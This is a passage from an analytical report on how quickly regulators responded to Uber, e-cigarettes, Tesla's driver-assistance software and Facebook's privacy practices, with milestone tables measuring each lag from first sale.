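*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title to mean building a business whose plan relies significantly on changing the law. Such a company starts in a legal gray area and grows until banning it would be unpopular. If regulators act against the company, it asks its customers to pressure politicians. Uber is one of the paper's main examples.

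The theory describes Uber's conduct better than it explains the outcome. In 2010 Uber was nowhere near too big to ban. Supporters started a petition that October, *Let UberCab be Uber*, but CPUC more likely left the order unenforced because Uber was too small to bother with. The company used the next two years to grow, so regulators' neglect seems to have mattered at least as much as its political campaigning.

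Flores and Rayle, who draw on 27 interviews with officials, company leaders and people in the taxi industry, give two officials most of the credit for what happened in 2012 and 2013. San Francisco's mayor, Ed Lee, kept the city's regulators from cracking down and steered the issue to the state, where the CPUC's president, Michael Peevey, favored a new category. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter also argue that elites mainly shaped the politics and that customers and drivers had little power of their own.

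That may understate the customers' role, since officials had reasons to protect a popular service even without an organized campaign. San Francisco's taxis were notoriously bad. In a 2001 study, people who phoned for one had only about a 40 percent chance of getting a ride. Lee would have found it harder to defend Uber if the city's taxis had been reliable.

Austin is a better test because customers could vote on the rules. The city required fingerprint checks, and Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace its rules with their own. They lost in May 2016, by roughly 56 percent to 44, and suspended service. The companies then appealed to the Texas legislature, which overrode local rules across the state a year later. That also helped one or both companies return to Houston, Corpus Christi and Galveston, according to Auto Rental News' *Bill to Help Uber, Lyft Re-Enter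 Texas Markets* (2017).

*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) defends regulatory entrepreneurship by arguing that it can create opportunities for democratic feedback. Austin is a difficult case for that view because voters there gave feedback and the state overruled them.

Elsewhere the strategy failed for longer. In Washington State, industry-backed bills to override local rules failed in 2015 and 2017, according to a report for the Washington State Legislature. The state overrode most of those rules in 2022, but as part of a deal that guaranteed drivers minimum pay. Flores and Rayle also cite Paris and Seoul, which banned rides from non-professional drivers entirely. Judging by these cases, growing quickly gave the companies time and bargaining power, and it was most effective where a sympathetic authority could overrule a hostile one.

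### Consumer enforcement

None of these disputes decided whether Uber treated people honestly once it was allowed to operate, and the FTC took up that question late. FTC staff wrote to Colorado's regulators in March 2013 about a different concern, that proposed rules might keep new apps out of the market. In June 2015 the agency held a public workshop on the "sharing economy", its first broad inquiry into such platforms.

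Local prosecutors were quicker. The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued Uber in December 2014 over its claims about background checks, and Uber settled in 2016 for at least $10 million.

The FTC's first case against Uber was about what the company told drivers. Uber had advertised that the median income of UberX drivers was more than $90,000 a year in New York and more than $74,000 in San Francisco. According to the FTC, the real medians were about $61,000 and $53,000, and fewer than one in ten drivers in those cities earned the advertised amounts. The agency also accused Uber of misleading drivers about the cost of its car financing. In January 2017, Uber agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case. A second settlement that August dealt with its promises about data security and employees' access to personal data.

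In April 2025 the FTC sued Uber over Uber One, a subscription that offers discounts on rides and deliveries. The agency alleged that Uber enrolled some customers without their consent, exaggerated the savings, and made them go through as many as 23 screens and 32 actions to cancel. Uber denied the charges and said that most people could cancel within 20 seconds. About twenty states joined the suit that December, and it was still pending at the end of 2025.

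The suit relies on ROSCA and the general ban on deception, so it does not depend on the click-to-cancel rule. Uber One went on sale in November 2021, about three and a half years before the complaint. That interval is a better measure of how fast the FTC responds to a new practice than the nearly fifteen years between Uber's launch and the complaint.

### Ride-hailing on the milestones

Lags run from Uber's launch in June 2010. The local column covers San Francisco and California.

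| Milestone | Local regulators | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | June 2010 | June 2010 |
| Mass use | By 2014, in San Francisco | By late 2015, nationally |
| First notice | October 2010 (4 months) | June 2015 (5 years) |
| First enforcement | October 2010 (4 months) | January 2017 (6 years 7 months) |
| Specific rule | September 2013 (3 years 3 months) | None (more than 16 years) |
| Standing outcome | Legal under a state license, with later changes to the insurance rules | Two settlements from 2017; subscription suit pending at the end of 2025 |

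The mass-use dates come from surveys and are probably inexact. By 2014 a quarter of San Francisco's residents were using ride-hailing services at least once a month, and in late 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 15 percent of American adults had used one.

Using the October 2010 order as the local enforcement date makes regulators look more effective than they were, because the order changed little except the company's name. Measuring to the first fines instead gives a lag of 29 months. The lag for the specific rule depends on which product is measured. The 2013 rules covered rides in drivers' own cars, which had been on sale to the public for only 15 months by then.

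## E-cigarettes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first treated e-cigarettes as an unlicensed version of an old product, much as California's regulators did with Uber. In 2009 it turned back imported e-cigarettes as unapproved medical products. The courts stopped this, and the first federal rule covering e-cigarettes did not take effect until August 2016, more than nine years after they went on sale. The rule's central requirement is FDA authorization for each product, but in late 2026 shops still sell many unauthorized ones.

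### The import ban and the *Sottera* ruling

An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapor that the user inhales. E-cigarettes entered the American market in 2007 (Cullen, Ambrose and colleagues, 2018, *Notes from the Field*). One early importer was Sottera, which does business as NJOY. On April 15, 2009, the FDA refused entry to an NJOY shipment because it appeared to contain an unapproved drug-device combination. Another importer, Smoking Everywhere, sued the FDA that month, and NJOY joined the case.

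The FDA had made a similar argument about ordinary cigarettes in 1996, and the Supreme Court had rejected it in 2000. The FDA may approve a drug only if it is safe and effective, so if cigarettes were drugs, the agency would have had to ban them, which Congress clearly did not intend. In June 2009, two months after the NJOY shipment, Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA a separate power over tobacco products.

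In January 2010, a district judge ordered the FDA to stop blocking the imports, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the order that December in *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010). The FDA argued that the Supreme Court's decision protected only products that Congress had already covered in specific laws, such as cigarettes and chewing tobacco. The appeals court read the decision as covering anything made from tobacco and sold without medical claims. NJOY extracted its nicotine from tobacco and advertised "smoking pleasure", so the 2009 statute applied. The FDA also warned that losing would leave it unable to steer e-cigarettes toward healthier designs. The court replied that the statute let the agency restrict sales and advertising and set product standards.

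The FDA could not yet use those powers on e-cigarettes. At first, the statute applied only to cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco. To regulate any other product, the agency had to issue a regulation "deeming" it subject to the statute. Until it did so for e-cigarettes, there was no federal minimum age for buying them.

### The 2016 rule

The FDA announced in 2011 that it would write the regulation, according to Kress's *FDA's Mitch Zeller provides update at Convenience Distribution Marketplace*. It published a proposal on April 25, 2014, which drew 135,000 comments, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Finalizes Tobacco Products Rule* (2016). The final rule was published on May 10, 2016, and took effect on August 8, five years and eight months after the *Sottera* ruling. More than three of those years passed before the proposal. Most of the time taken by the second magnet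 rule also came before its proposal.

The FDA's *Deeming Tobacco Products To Be Subject to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2016) covers cigars, pipe tobacco and hookah as well as e-cigarettes. It banned sales to anyone under 18, free samples, and vending machines in places that minors can enter. Manufacturers had to register and list their ingredients, and nicotine warnings became compulsory two years later. These rules were fairly simple to apply, unlike premarket authorization.

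### Premarket authorization and its moving deadline

A tobacco product needs the FDA's permission to be sold in the United States unless it was already on the market on February 15, 2007. Products that closely resemble an older one can use one of two shortcuts, but in 2016 the FDA had identified only one e-cigarette that might have been on sale on that date. Nearly every manufacturer therefore had to file a full application and show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health".

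Unlike the test for medicines, that test weighs the effect on the whole population, including people who would not otherwise have used nicotine. In practice, a company must show that its product helps adult smokers quit or switch without attracting teenagers, as Perrone (2026) explains in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*.

Strictly applied, the rule would have made almost every e-cigarette illegal on August 8, 2016. The FDA instead promised to delay enforcing the requirement for a limited time for products already on sale. Its 2014 proposal would have let those products stay on sale for as long as its review took. Two dozen health organizations objected, and the final rule limited that period to one year. Products launched after August 8 got no grace period. The deadlines then changed four times.

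| Decision | Applications due | How long a product could stay on sale during review |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, May 2016 | August 2018 | Until August 2019 |
| FDA, May 2017 | November 2018 | Until November 2019 |
| FDA, August 2017 | August 2022 | Until the FDA decided |
| Federal court, July 2019 | May 12, 2020 | One year from application |
| Federal court, April 2020 | September 9, 2020 | One year from application |

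Pediatricians and health groups sued over the August 2017 postponement. In May 2019 Judge Paul Grimm of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland struck it down because the FDA had not asked for public comment. The plaintiffs wanted applications due within four months. The FDA replied that so short a deadline could leave stores without e-cigarettes and send former smokers back to cigarettes, and it suggested ten months if the court set a deadline. Grimm chose ten months, and in *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019) he described "a shockingly low rate of filings" and predicted that the industry would keep stalling without a deadline. The court later extended the deadline to September at the FDA's request because of the pandemic.

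### Juul and the rise in youth vaping

Juul went on sale in June 2015, fourteen months before the rule took effect, so it qualified for the grace period. The National Youth Tobacco Survey, a yearly federal survey of students in grades 6 to 12, counts anyone who vaped in the past 30 days as a current user.

| Year | High school students who vaped | Main steps that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.7% | FDA postpones applications to 2022 (August) |
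| 2018 | 20.8% | Juul pulls most flavors from shops (November) |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Court shortens the deadline (July); federal minimum age rises to 21 (December) |
| 2020 | 19.6% | FDA targets flavored cartridges (February); applications due (September) |
| 2021 | 11.3% (not comparable) | First denials of flavored products (August) |
| 2022 | 14.1% | FDA denies Juul (June); first injunction suits, against six firms (October) |
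| 2023 | 10.0% | – |
| 2024 | 7.8% | FDA authorizes NJOY menthol products (June) |
| 2025 | 5.2% of all students surveyed | Supreme Court backs FDA on flavors (April); FDA authorizes Juul (July) |

*E-cigarette Use among Middle and High School Students* (Wang, Neff and colleagues, 2020) gives the figures for 2017, 2019 and 2020, and *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Jamal, Park-Lee and colleagues) gives those for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 figure, from *Tobacco product use among middle and high school students* (Park-Lee, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), includes middle schools, where fewer students vape. Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth* reports that the figure for middle and high school students together was 20 percent in 2019 and 6 percent in 2024. Use has clearly fallen a long way, though the latest drop was not statistically significant.

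The survey moved from paper to electronic questionnaires in 2019, which may explain a little of that year's rise. In 2021 many students answered from home because of the pandemic, so the apparent rebound in 2022 may not be real.

### What the timing suggests about cause

The 2016 rule and the 2017 postponement came before the peak. The higher minimum age, the application deadline and every denial came after it.

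Health groups blame the postponement in particular. The court found that the FDA's delay had contributed to the surge, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *American Academy of Pediatrics, et al. v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019), a summary from a database run by one of the plaintiffs. But the postponement is hard to blame for the peak itself. Under the original timetable, Juul could have applied in August 2018 and stayed on sale until August 2019, and students completed the 2019 survey between February and May. The old deadline might have removed small companies that could not afford an application, but Juul could have paid for one.

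The earlier delay probably mattered more. Juul could use the grace period only because it was already on sale in August 2016. If the FDA had finished its rule by the spring of 2015, more than four years after *Sottera*, Juul would have needed authorization before its launch. The requirement has not kept later products off the market, so something similar might have sold anyway. But an American company with investors and a head office is much easier to stop than a changing set of importers.

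Juul does not explain all youth vaping, either. In 2015, when Juul had just launched, 16 percent of high school students already vaped. The share had fallen to about 11 percent by the 2016 survey, which was taken before the rule took effect.

The decline after 2019 also began before authorization could have caused it. Students took the 2020 survey between January and mid-March, months before applications were due. By then Juul had withdrawn its fruit and mint flavors, Congress had raised the minimum purchase age, and an outbreak of lung injuries, linked mainly to cannabis vapes, had killed dozens of people. The FDA's action against flavored cartridges began partway through the survey. One national figure a year is not enough to determine how much each of these events contributed to the decline.

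Some students also substituted disposables for cartridges. The FDA's cartridge policy left flavored disposables on sale, and use of disposables among high school students who vaped had risen by 1,000 percent in a year, from a small base, according to CDC's *Youth e-cigarette use is down, but 3.6 million still use e-cigarettes* (2020). Two-thirds of the students who vaped in 2025 used disposables, as Park-Lee and colleagues found, and about 90 percent used flavors, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *National Survey Shows Long-Term Drop in Youth Tobacco Use* (2026). The FDA has authorized few disposables and few flavored products. Enforcement may have helped reduce youth use since 2022, but it did not clear these products from the market.

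### Juul, flavors and the unauthorized market

The FDA denied Juul's application in June 2022, citing gaps and conflicts in the company's data on toxic substances. An appeals court suspended the order the next day, and the agency soon put it on hold to review the application again. The FDA withdrew the denial in 2024 and authorized Juul's device, with tobacco and menthol cartridges, in July 2025. By then Juul had been on sale for ten years, and its application had been pending for five of them. The FDA authorized a newer version with age verification in August 2026 (CBS News, *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*, 2026).

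The FDA issued bulk rejections to most makers of sweet-flavored liquids because they had not shown that sweet flavors helped smokers more than tobacco flavor did. Some makers sued, arguing that the agency had changed its requirements after they applied. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*.

The FDA lost on a different ground in August 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that the FDA's repeated denials amounted to a rule, which the agency should have opened to public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*. The decision covers more than 1.2 million products, as Anderson (2026) reports in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*. That total counts every combination of flavor and strength as a separate product, so it is a poor measure of sales.

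No official count of unauthorized sales exists. Altria, the tobacco company that now owns NJOY, estimated in early 2025 that illicit disposables made up more than 60 percent of the American market. That estimate may be too high, since Altria competes with those sellers and wants the government to act against them, but even a considerably lower figure would mean that much of the market is unauthorized.

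### Policy in 2026

In May 2026 the FDA authorized four products from Glas, including the first fruit flavors. Smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely over three months, but mango and blueberry did no better than tobacco flavor, according to an agency memo that Perrone describes. The FDA had rejected other flavored products for that reason, but it made an exception for Glas because buyers have to unlock each device, which the agency thought would keep young people from using it.

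Three days later the agency issued a broader policy. Unauthorized products remain illegal, but the FDA generally will not prioritize enforcement against those whose applications it has accepted and filed for review. The policy "does not legalize" anything or create a safe harbor, as National Law Review's *FDA's New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026) notes. But it restores much of the tolerance of 2017 and covers products that had no grace period under the 2016 rule.

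Some officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the policy only the night before, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026), and the public had no chance to comment. Advocacy groups have challenged the policy in court, the Tobacco Law Blog reports. The challenge looks serious because Judge Grimm struck down the 2017 postponement for also skipping public comment, although his ruling does not bind other courts.

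Border enforcement has also been inconsistent. By September, the administration had stepped up action against unauthorized vapes (Rowe, 2026, *Senate Republicans urge Trump to press Xi over illicit Chinese vapes*). But in November, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had ordered officials in late August to release impounded vapes worth tens of millions of dollars. According to Raw Story's summary, *Father-son Trump insiders tied to White House release of millions in seized products* (2026), the order followed private conversations with Chris LaCivita, a political adviser to President Trump, and LaCivita's son, a lobbyist.

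### Was the delay harmful?

Health groups, including the American Lung Association, argue that the delay let manufacturers sell a huge variety of child-friendly flavors and build a youth market. The opposing view is that the delay kept a less harmful product available to people who would otherwise smoke. The FDA gave some weight to both views. In 2016 it accepted that flavors might help some adults quit smoking, but in 2019 it told the Maryland court that the evidence on quitting was insufficient. Trials since then have generally found that more smokers quit with nicotine e-cigarettes than with patches or gum, which strengthens the second view.

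Only 1.8 percent of high school students smoked cigarettes in 2025, compared with nearly 30 percent around 2000, although officials feared in 2018 that vaping would lead a new generation to smoke. The decline began long before e-cigarettes, so vaping may not have contributed to it, but vaping did not reverse it either. The remaining harm is nicotine addiction itself, and about two in five of the students who vaped in 2025 did so on at least 20 days a month.

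The balance between the two effects depends on how many smokers switched because e-cigarettes stayed on sale, which nobody has measured well. But the second view is a better argument for delaying authorization than for delaying the whole rule. The FDA could have set a minimum age and banned free samples in 2012 while leaving e-cigarettes on sale to adults, as it did in 2016. It is less clear how much this would have helped, because most states banned sales to minors before the federal rule and teenagers vaped anyway.

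Slow authorization can also hurt smokers by leaving them few legal products to switch to. The FDA's backlog is so large that the agency routinely misses its statutory deadline for decisions, according to Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules for approving nicotine products* (2026), and in September 2026 the agency promised a simpler process.

### E-cigarettes on the milestones

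The table covers federal action only.

| Milestone | Date | Lag from first sale |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Early 2007 | – |
| Mass use | By 2014 | About 7 years |
| First notice | July 2009 | About 2½ years |
| First enforcement | April 2009 | About 2 years |
| Specific rule | August 8, 2016 | About 9½ years |
| Standing outcome | Rule in force; authorization still required but unevenly enforced, with the 2026 policy under challenge | – |

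The mass-use date comes from a federal survey in which about one in eight adults had tried an e-cigarette by 2014. One in ten smokers, the intended users, had probably tried one several years earlier. The FDA was refusing shipments at the border before it issued a public warning about e-cigarettes, so enforcement came before notice. As with the order to UberCab, the early enforcement date makes the regulator's response look better than it was, since a court had undone the import ban within nine months. Measuring from Juul's launch instead would cut the lag for the specific rule to 14 months, but the rule let Juul stay on sale.

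## Driver-assistance software in cars

Unlike a new e-cigarette, which by law needs the FDA's permission before it goes on sale, a new car needs no prior approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates possible defects afterward. It opened its first investigation of Tesla's Autopilot eight months after the software's release, but Tesla did not recall Autopilot until more than eight years after the release. Tesla carried out the recall through a software update, and within five months NHTSA was investigating whether the update had worked.

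European regulators approve vehicles before sale. In March 2026 the Dutch authority, RDW, was still reviewing Tesla's more advanced software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to CBT News. American drivers had already been using it for years.

### What the software does

Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that slows for the vehicle ahead. Tesla designed it for highways with entrance and exit ramps. FSD also drives on city streets, where it makes turns and responds to traffic lights.

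Both are "Level 2" systems on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering body. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. The driver therefore "remains fully responsible at all times", as NHTSA put it in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), and that includes obeying traffic laws.

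The manufacturer may still be at fault, because under American law a design can be defective if it leads to misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen. Most of the dispute over Autopilot has been about whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers paying attention.

### The first investigation

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. On May 7, 2016, a Model S with Autopilot on hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. It was probably the first American death in a car that was partly driving itself, according to Consumer Watchdog's *U.S. Ends Probe Of Fatal Tesla Crash; No Recall*. The trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but the driver neither braked nor steered away.

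NHTSA opened an investigation on June 28, 2016, and closed it on January 19, 2017, without a recall. In *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), it reported finding no defect in Autopilot or in the car's automatic emergency braking. The braking system was built to prevent rear-end collisions, and none of the dozen carmakers NHTSA surveyed had one designed to stop for crossing traffic.

NHTSA accepted that some drivers would stop paying attention, but it found that Tesla had considered this risk and that its safeguards appeared to address it. If the car did not detect hands on the wheel, it showed a warning, then sounded two chimes, then slowed down. In September 2016, while the investigation was open, Tesla added a "strikeout" that disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip if the driver ignored the warnings. NHTSA counted this change in Tesla's favor.

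The most widely noticed finding was that Tesla's crash rate fell by almost 40 percent after Autosteer was installed. NHTSA counted 86 crashes with airbag deployments in about 65 million miles before installation (roughly 1.3 per million miles) and 192 in about 236 million miles after it (roughly 0.8 per million miles).

Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistical consultancy, had to sue to get the data. Its paper *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) showed that the drop in the crash rate came from missing mileage. For thousands of cars, Tesla had supplied one odometer reading from before Autosteer was installed and another from after, and NHTSA left out the miles driven in between. Most of the missing miles were in cars with little recorded driving before Autosteer, which made the earlier crash rate look too high. Among the 5,714 cars with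 complete records, the rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 after installation.

That rise is not good evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. The complete records covered only 13 percent of the cars, and in the consultancy's model, cars driven farther were less likely to crash, which suggests further problems with the data. The 40 percent figure is not good evidence that Autosteer prevented crashes either. NHTSA did not mention that figure when it explained why it had closed the case.

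### Crash reports and the second investigation

In April 2021, NHTSA (2021) demanded more information from Tesla without opening a formal investigation. On June 29 it issued a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 automation or higher. Before then, it had depended on owners' complaints, news reports and individual demands for data. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA received reports of 510 Tesla crashes under the order.

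A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Tesla's cars transmit crash data mostly when an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Most of Tesla's competitors know even less, because they wait for customers to file claims. A simple count of reports can therefore make Tesla look worse than a company that collects less data.

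NHTSA opened its second investigation on August 13, 2021, after eleven crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In June 2022, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before seeking a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026).

By then NHTSA had evidence that Tesla's main safeguard did not work as intended, because drivers could pass its check for hands on the wheel without watching the road. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers sixteen crashes at emergency scenes or with road maintenance vehicles. Where there was video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all eleven crashes with detailed data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel. In nine of them, it had given no warning about attention until the final minute before the crash.

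### Why the second conclusion differed

NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The table combines the counts in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
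| Driver turned off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Test version of FSD in use | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not fully in use, too little data, or other reasons | 414 | 15 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. The agency could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of those, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with data on braking, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

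NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems. Most of them paused when the driver steered a little, then resumed. Autopilot resisted the driver and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage people from steering. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a capable system with weak checks on the driver.

The legal test had not changed much since 2017, when NHTSA cited a 1975 court decision that foreseeable misuse can amount to a defect and wrote that manufacturers should design for inattentive drivers. But in 2017 the agency had much less evidence that Tesla's safeguards were failing. Most of the crashes it reviewed had developed in under four seconds, and it considered a distraction as long as the one in the Florida crash uncommon. The later case covered more than two million cars, up from 43,781 in 2017, so failures that had seemed isolated now formed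 a pattern.

Neither investigation established whether Autopilot makes driving safer overall. NHTSA acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's data left the crash rate uncertain. Quality Control Systems Corp. cited insurance data showing 13 percent fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot but no significant change in injury claims. Autopilot could prevent some crashes and still have a defect that causes others.

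### A recall by software update

NHTSA discussed its tentative conclusions with Tesla from October 16 to December 4, 2023. The next day Tesla decided on a voluntary recall, "while not concurring" with the agency's analysis, as it wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The recall, filed on December 12, covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla with Autosteer in the United States.

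Tesla sent the cars a software update, so owners did not have to take them anywhere. The update made warnings more prominent, simplified turning Autosteer on and off, and added checks when drivers used it away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer. By January 2026 Tesla had updated almost 99 percent of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The owners of some recalled hoverboards, by contrast, can no longer get any remedy.

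On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed the second investigation and opened an inquiry into whether the recall's software update worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and mentions concerns from the agency's own tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and a driver could easily reverse that part. NHTSA also wanted to know why the recall did not include other updates Tesla had released that seemed to address the same problems.

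Twenty crashes among two million cars are not enough to show that the remedy failed. That would require comparing similar driving before and after the update, and the gaps in Tesla's data make this difficult. NHTSA does not appear to have published a result by late 2026.

### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has also opened two broad investigations of FSD. One, begun in October 2024, concerns its performance in sun glare, fog and dust. Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021 and now relies on cameras and on software that is supposed to detect when their view is impaired. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software failed to detect this or gave a warning only just before impact. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and expanded it from 2.4 million cars to 3.2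 million.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023, but Tesla did not submit the report until June 27, 2024. It began developing an update the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

The other investigation began in October 2025, after reports of FSD running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. NHTSA started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that had injured 23 people. Some cars had stopped at a red light and then driven into the intersection, which a supervising driver has little reason to expect. NHTSA is therefore examining whether FSD acts too suddenly for a person to supervise it, in which case telling drivers to pay attention would not solve the problem.

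In June 2026 NHTSA opened a special investigation after a Tesla using an automated driving feature crashed into a Texas home and killed a woman inside, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). By October it was also reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

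### Investigating software that keeps changing

Tesla can change its software while NHTSA is still studying the crashes that an earlier version caused. Tesla released an FSD update the same week the red-light investigation became public, according to Carrier Management (2025). It also acted to fix the problem at one Maryland intersection where several of the incidents had occurred.

Such updates can make an investigation unnecessary. In early 2025 NHTSA began investigating a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. Tesla released six updates during the investigation, according to Electrek. NHTSA found about 100 crashes but no injuries, and closed the case in April 2026 (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). For a minor hazard, this was probably a better result than a long dispute over a recall.

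The drawback is that a company can repair a dangerous defect without admitting that it exists. Without a recall, the company does not have to notify owners or file public reports on how many cars have the remedy. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla to list every change relevant to the traffic violations, explain its effect on safety, and state whether a recall would cover it. If not, Tesla had to give its technical or legal reasons. In July 2026, NHTSA made similar demands about visibility because Tesla had publicly claimed to have eliminated the glare problem and the agency did not know which cars had the new capability (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

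Besides Tesla's remedy, NHTSA has questioned one from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into Waymo's software recall over violations around school buses. CBT News reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy.

### The product names and the Miami verdict

In 2017 NHTSA considered the name "Autopilot" outside the scope of its investigation. By 2024 it thought the name might lead drivers to trust the system too much, and noted that other companies generally used more modest words such as "assist". But the recall did not require Tesla to change the name.

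California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, began a separate case in 2022 over Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025, an administrative judge found that "Full Self-Driving" was plainly false and that "Autopilot" was part of a pattern of deliberate ambiguity. Tesla argued that there was no evidence of harm to consumers, but the judge held that the department did not need any. The judge called for a 30-day license suspension, which the state put on hold to give Tesla time to comply. On February 17, 2026, the department announced that it would not suspend the license because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and had added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving". This account follows Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news summary.

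The case took more than three years and never interrupted Tesla's sales, but it changed the company's marketing. It had little effect on Tesla's safety claims. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading statistics.

A private lawsuit has produced a much larger penalty. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a crash in which a car on Autopilot ran a stop sign, killing one person and seriously injuring another. AutoGuide's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* gives the award as $329 million, which includes the driver's share. Tesla's part was about $243 million, and Sina reports that the judge later upheld it. The verdict shows that a jury can hold the manufacturer responsible even when the driver is also legally responsible.

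### Driver assistance on the milestones

Lags run from Autopilot's release in October 2015 for NHTSA, and from October 2016, when Tesla began selling FSD, for California.

| Milestone | NHTSA: Autopilot's safety | California: product names |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | October 2015 | October 2016 |
| Mass use | Not reached among all adults | Not reached among all adults |
| First notice | June 28, 2016 (8 months) | By 2022 |
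| First enforcement | December 12, 2023 (8 years 2 months) | 2022 (about 6 years) |
| Specific rule | None by late 2026 (more than 11 years) | January 2023 (6 years 3 months) |
| Standing outcome | Recall in force, with no published result from the inquiry into its remedy | Marketing changed; no suspension |

California's specific rule is a state law that prohibits naming or marketing a partly automated system in a way that implies the car can drive itself. The federal column is marked as censored because no specific federal rule had been issued by the end of the period covered. NHTSA's 2021 reporting order is binding and came five years and eight months after Autopilot's release, but it governs what companies report and sets no requirements for the software.

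The federal enforcement date applies only to Autopilot. Tesla had recalled the test version of FSD over narrower faults by early 2022, so counting any recall of its driver-assistance software would shorten the lag to just over six years. The date of first notice makes NHTSA look faster than it was, because the investigation it opened in 2016 ended without a recall, and the one that led to the Autopilot recall began in 2021.

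## Social networks and personal data

The FTC needed two cases to fine Facebook, much as NHTSA needed two investigations to get a recall of Autopilot. Facebook settled privacy charges in 2011 without paying anything. In 2019 it paid $5 billion, largely because the first settlement had exposed it to fines for any further violation. States did not sue Meta, Facebook's parent company, over compulsive use by minors until 2023, more than sixteen years after Facebook opened to the public.

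### The 2011 settlement

Facebook launched in February 2004 for students at Harvard and opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. Its first privacy disputes were with its own users, who protested in 2006 when the new News Feed broadcast their activity to friends, and in 2007 over Beacon, which told friends what they had bought on other websites. Facebook added privacy controls after the first protest and eventually shut Beacon down.

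In December 2009, Facebook made public some information that users might have marked as private, such as their lists of friends. The privacy group EPIC and several other organizations complained to the FTC. They also called Facebook's policies on outside developers deceptive, according to EPIC's *FTC Facebook Settlement*. The FTC announced its charges and a settlement together on November 29, 2011. By then Facebook had more than 800 million users, as Liedtke (2011) reported in *Facebook makes privacy pledge in FTC settlement*.

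Most of the FTC's charges against Facebook were about broken promises. The FTC alleged that Facebook had shared personal information with advertisers after saying it would not, and had left photos accessible after users deleted their accounts. The charge that mattered most later was that Facebook passed users' information to apps their friends used, even when those users had chosen the "Friends Only" setting.

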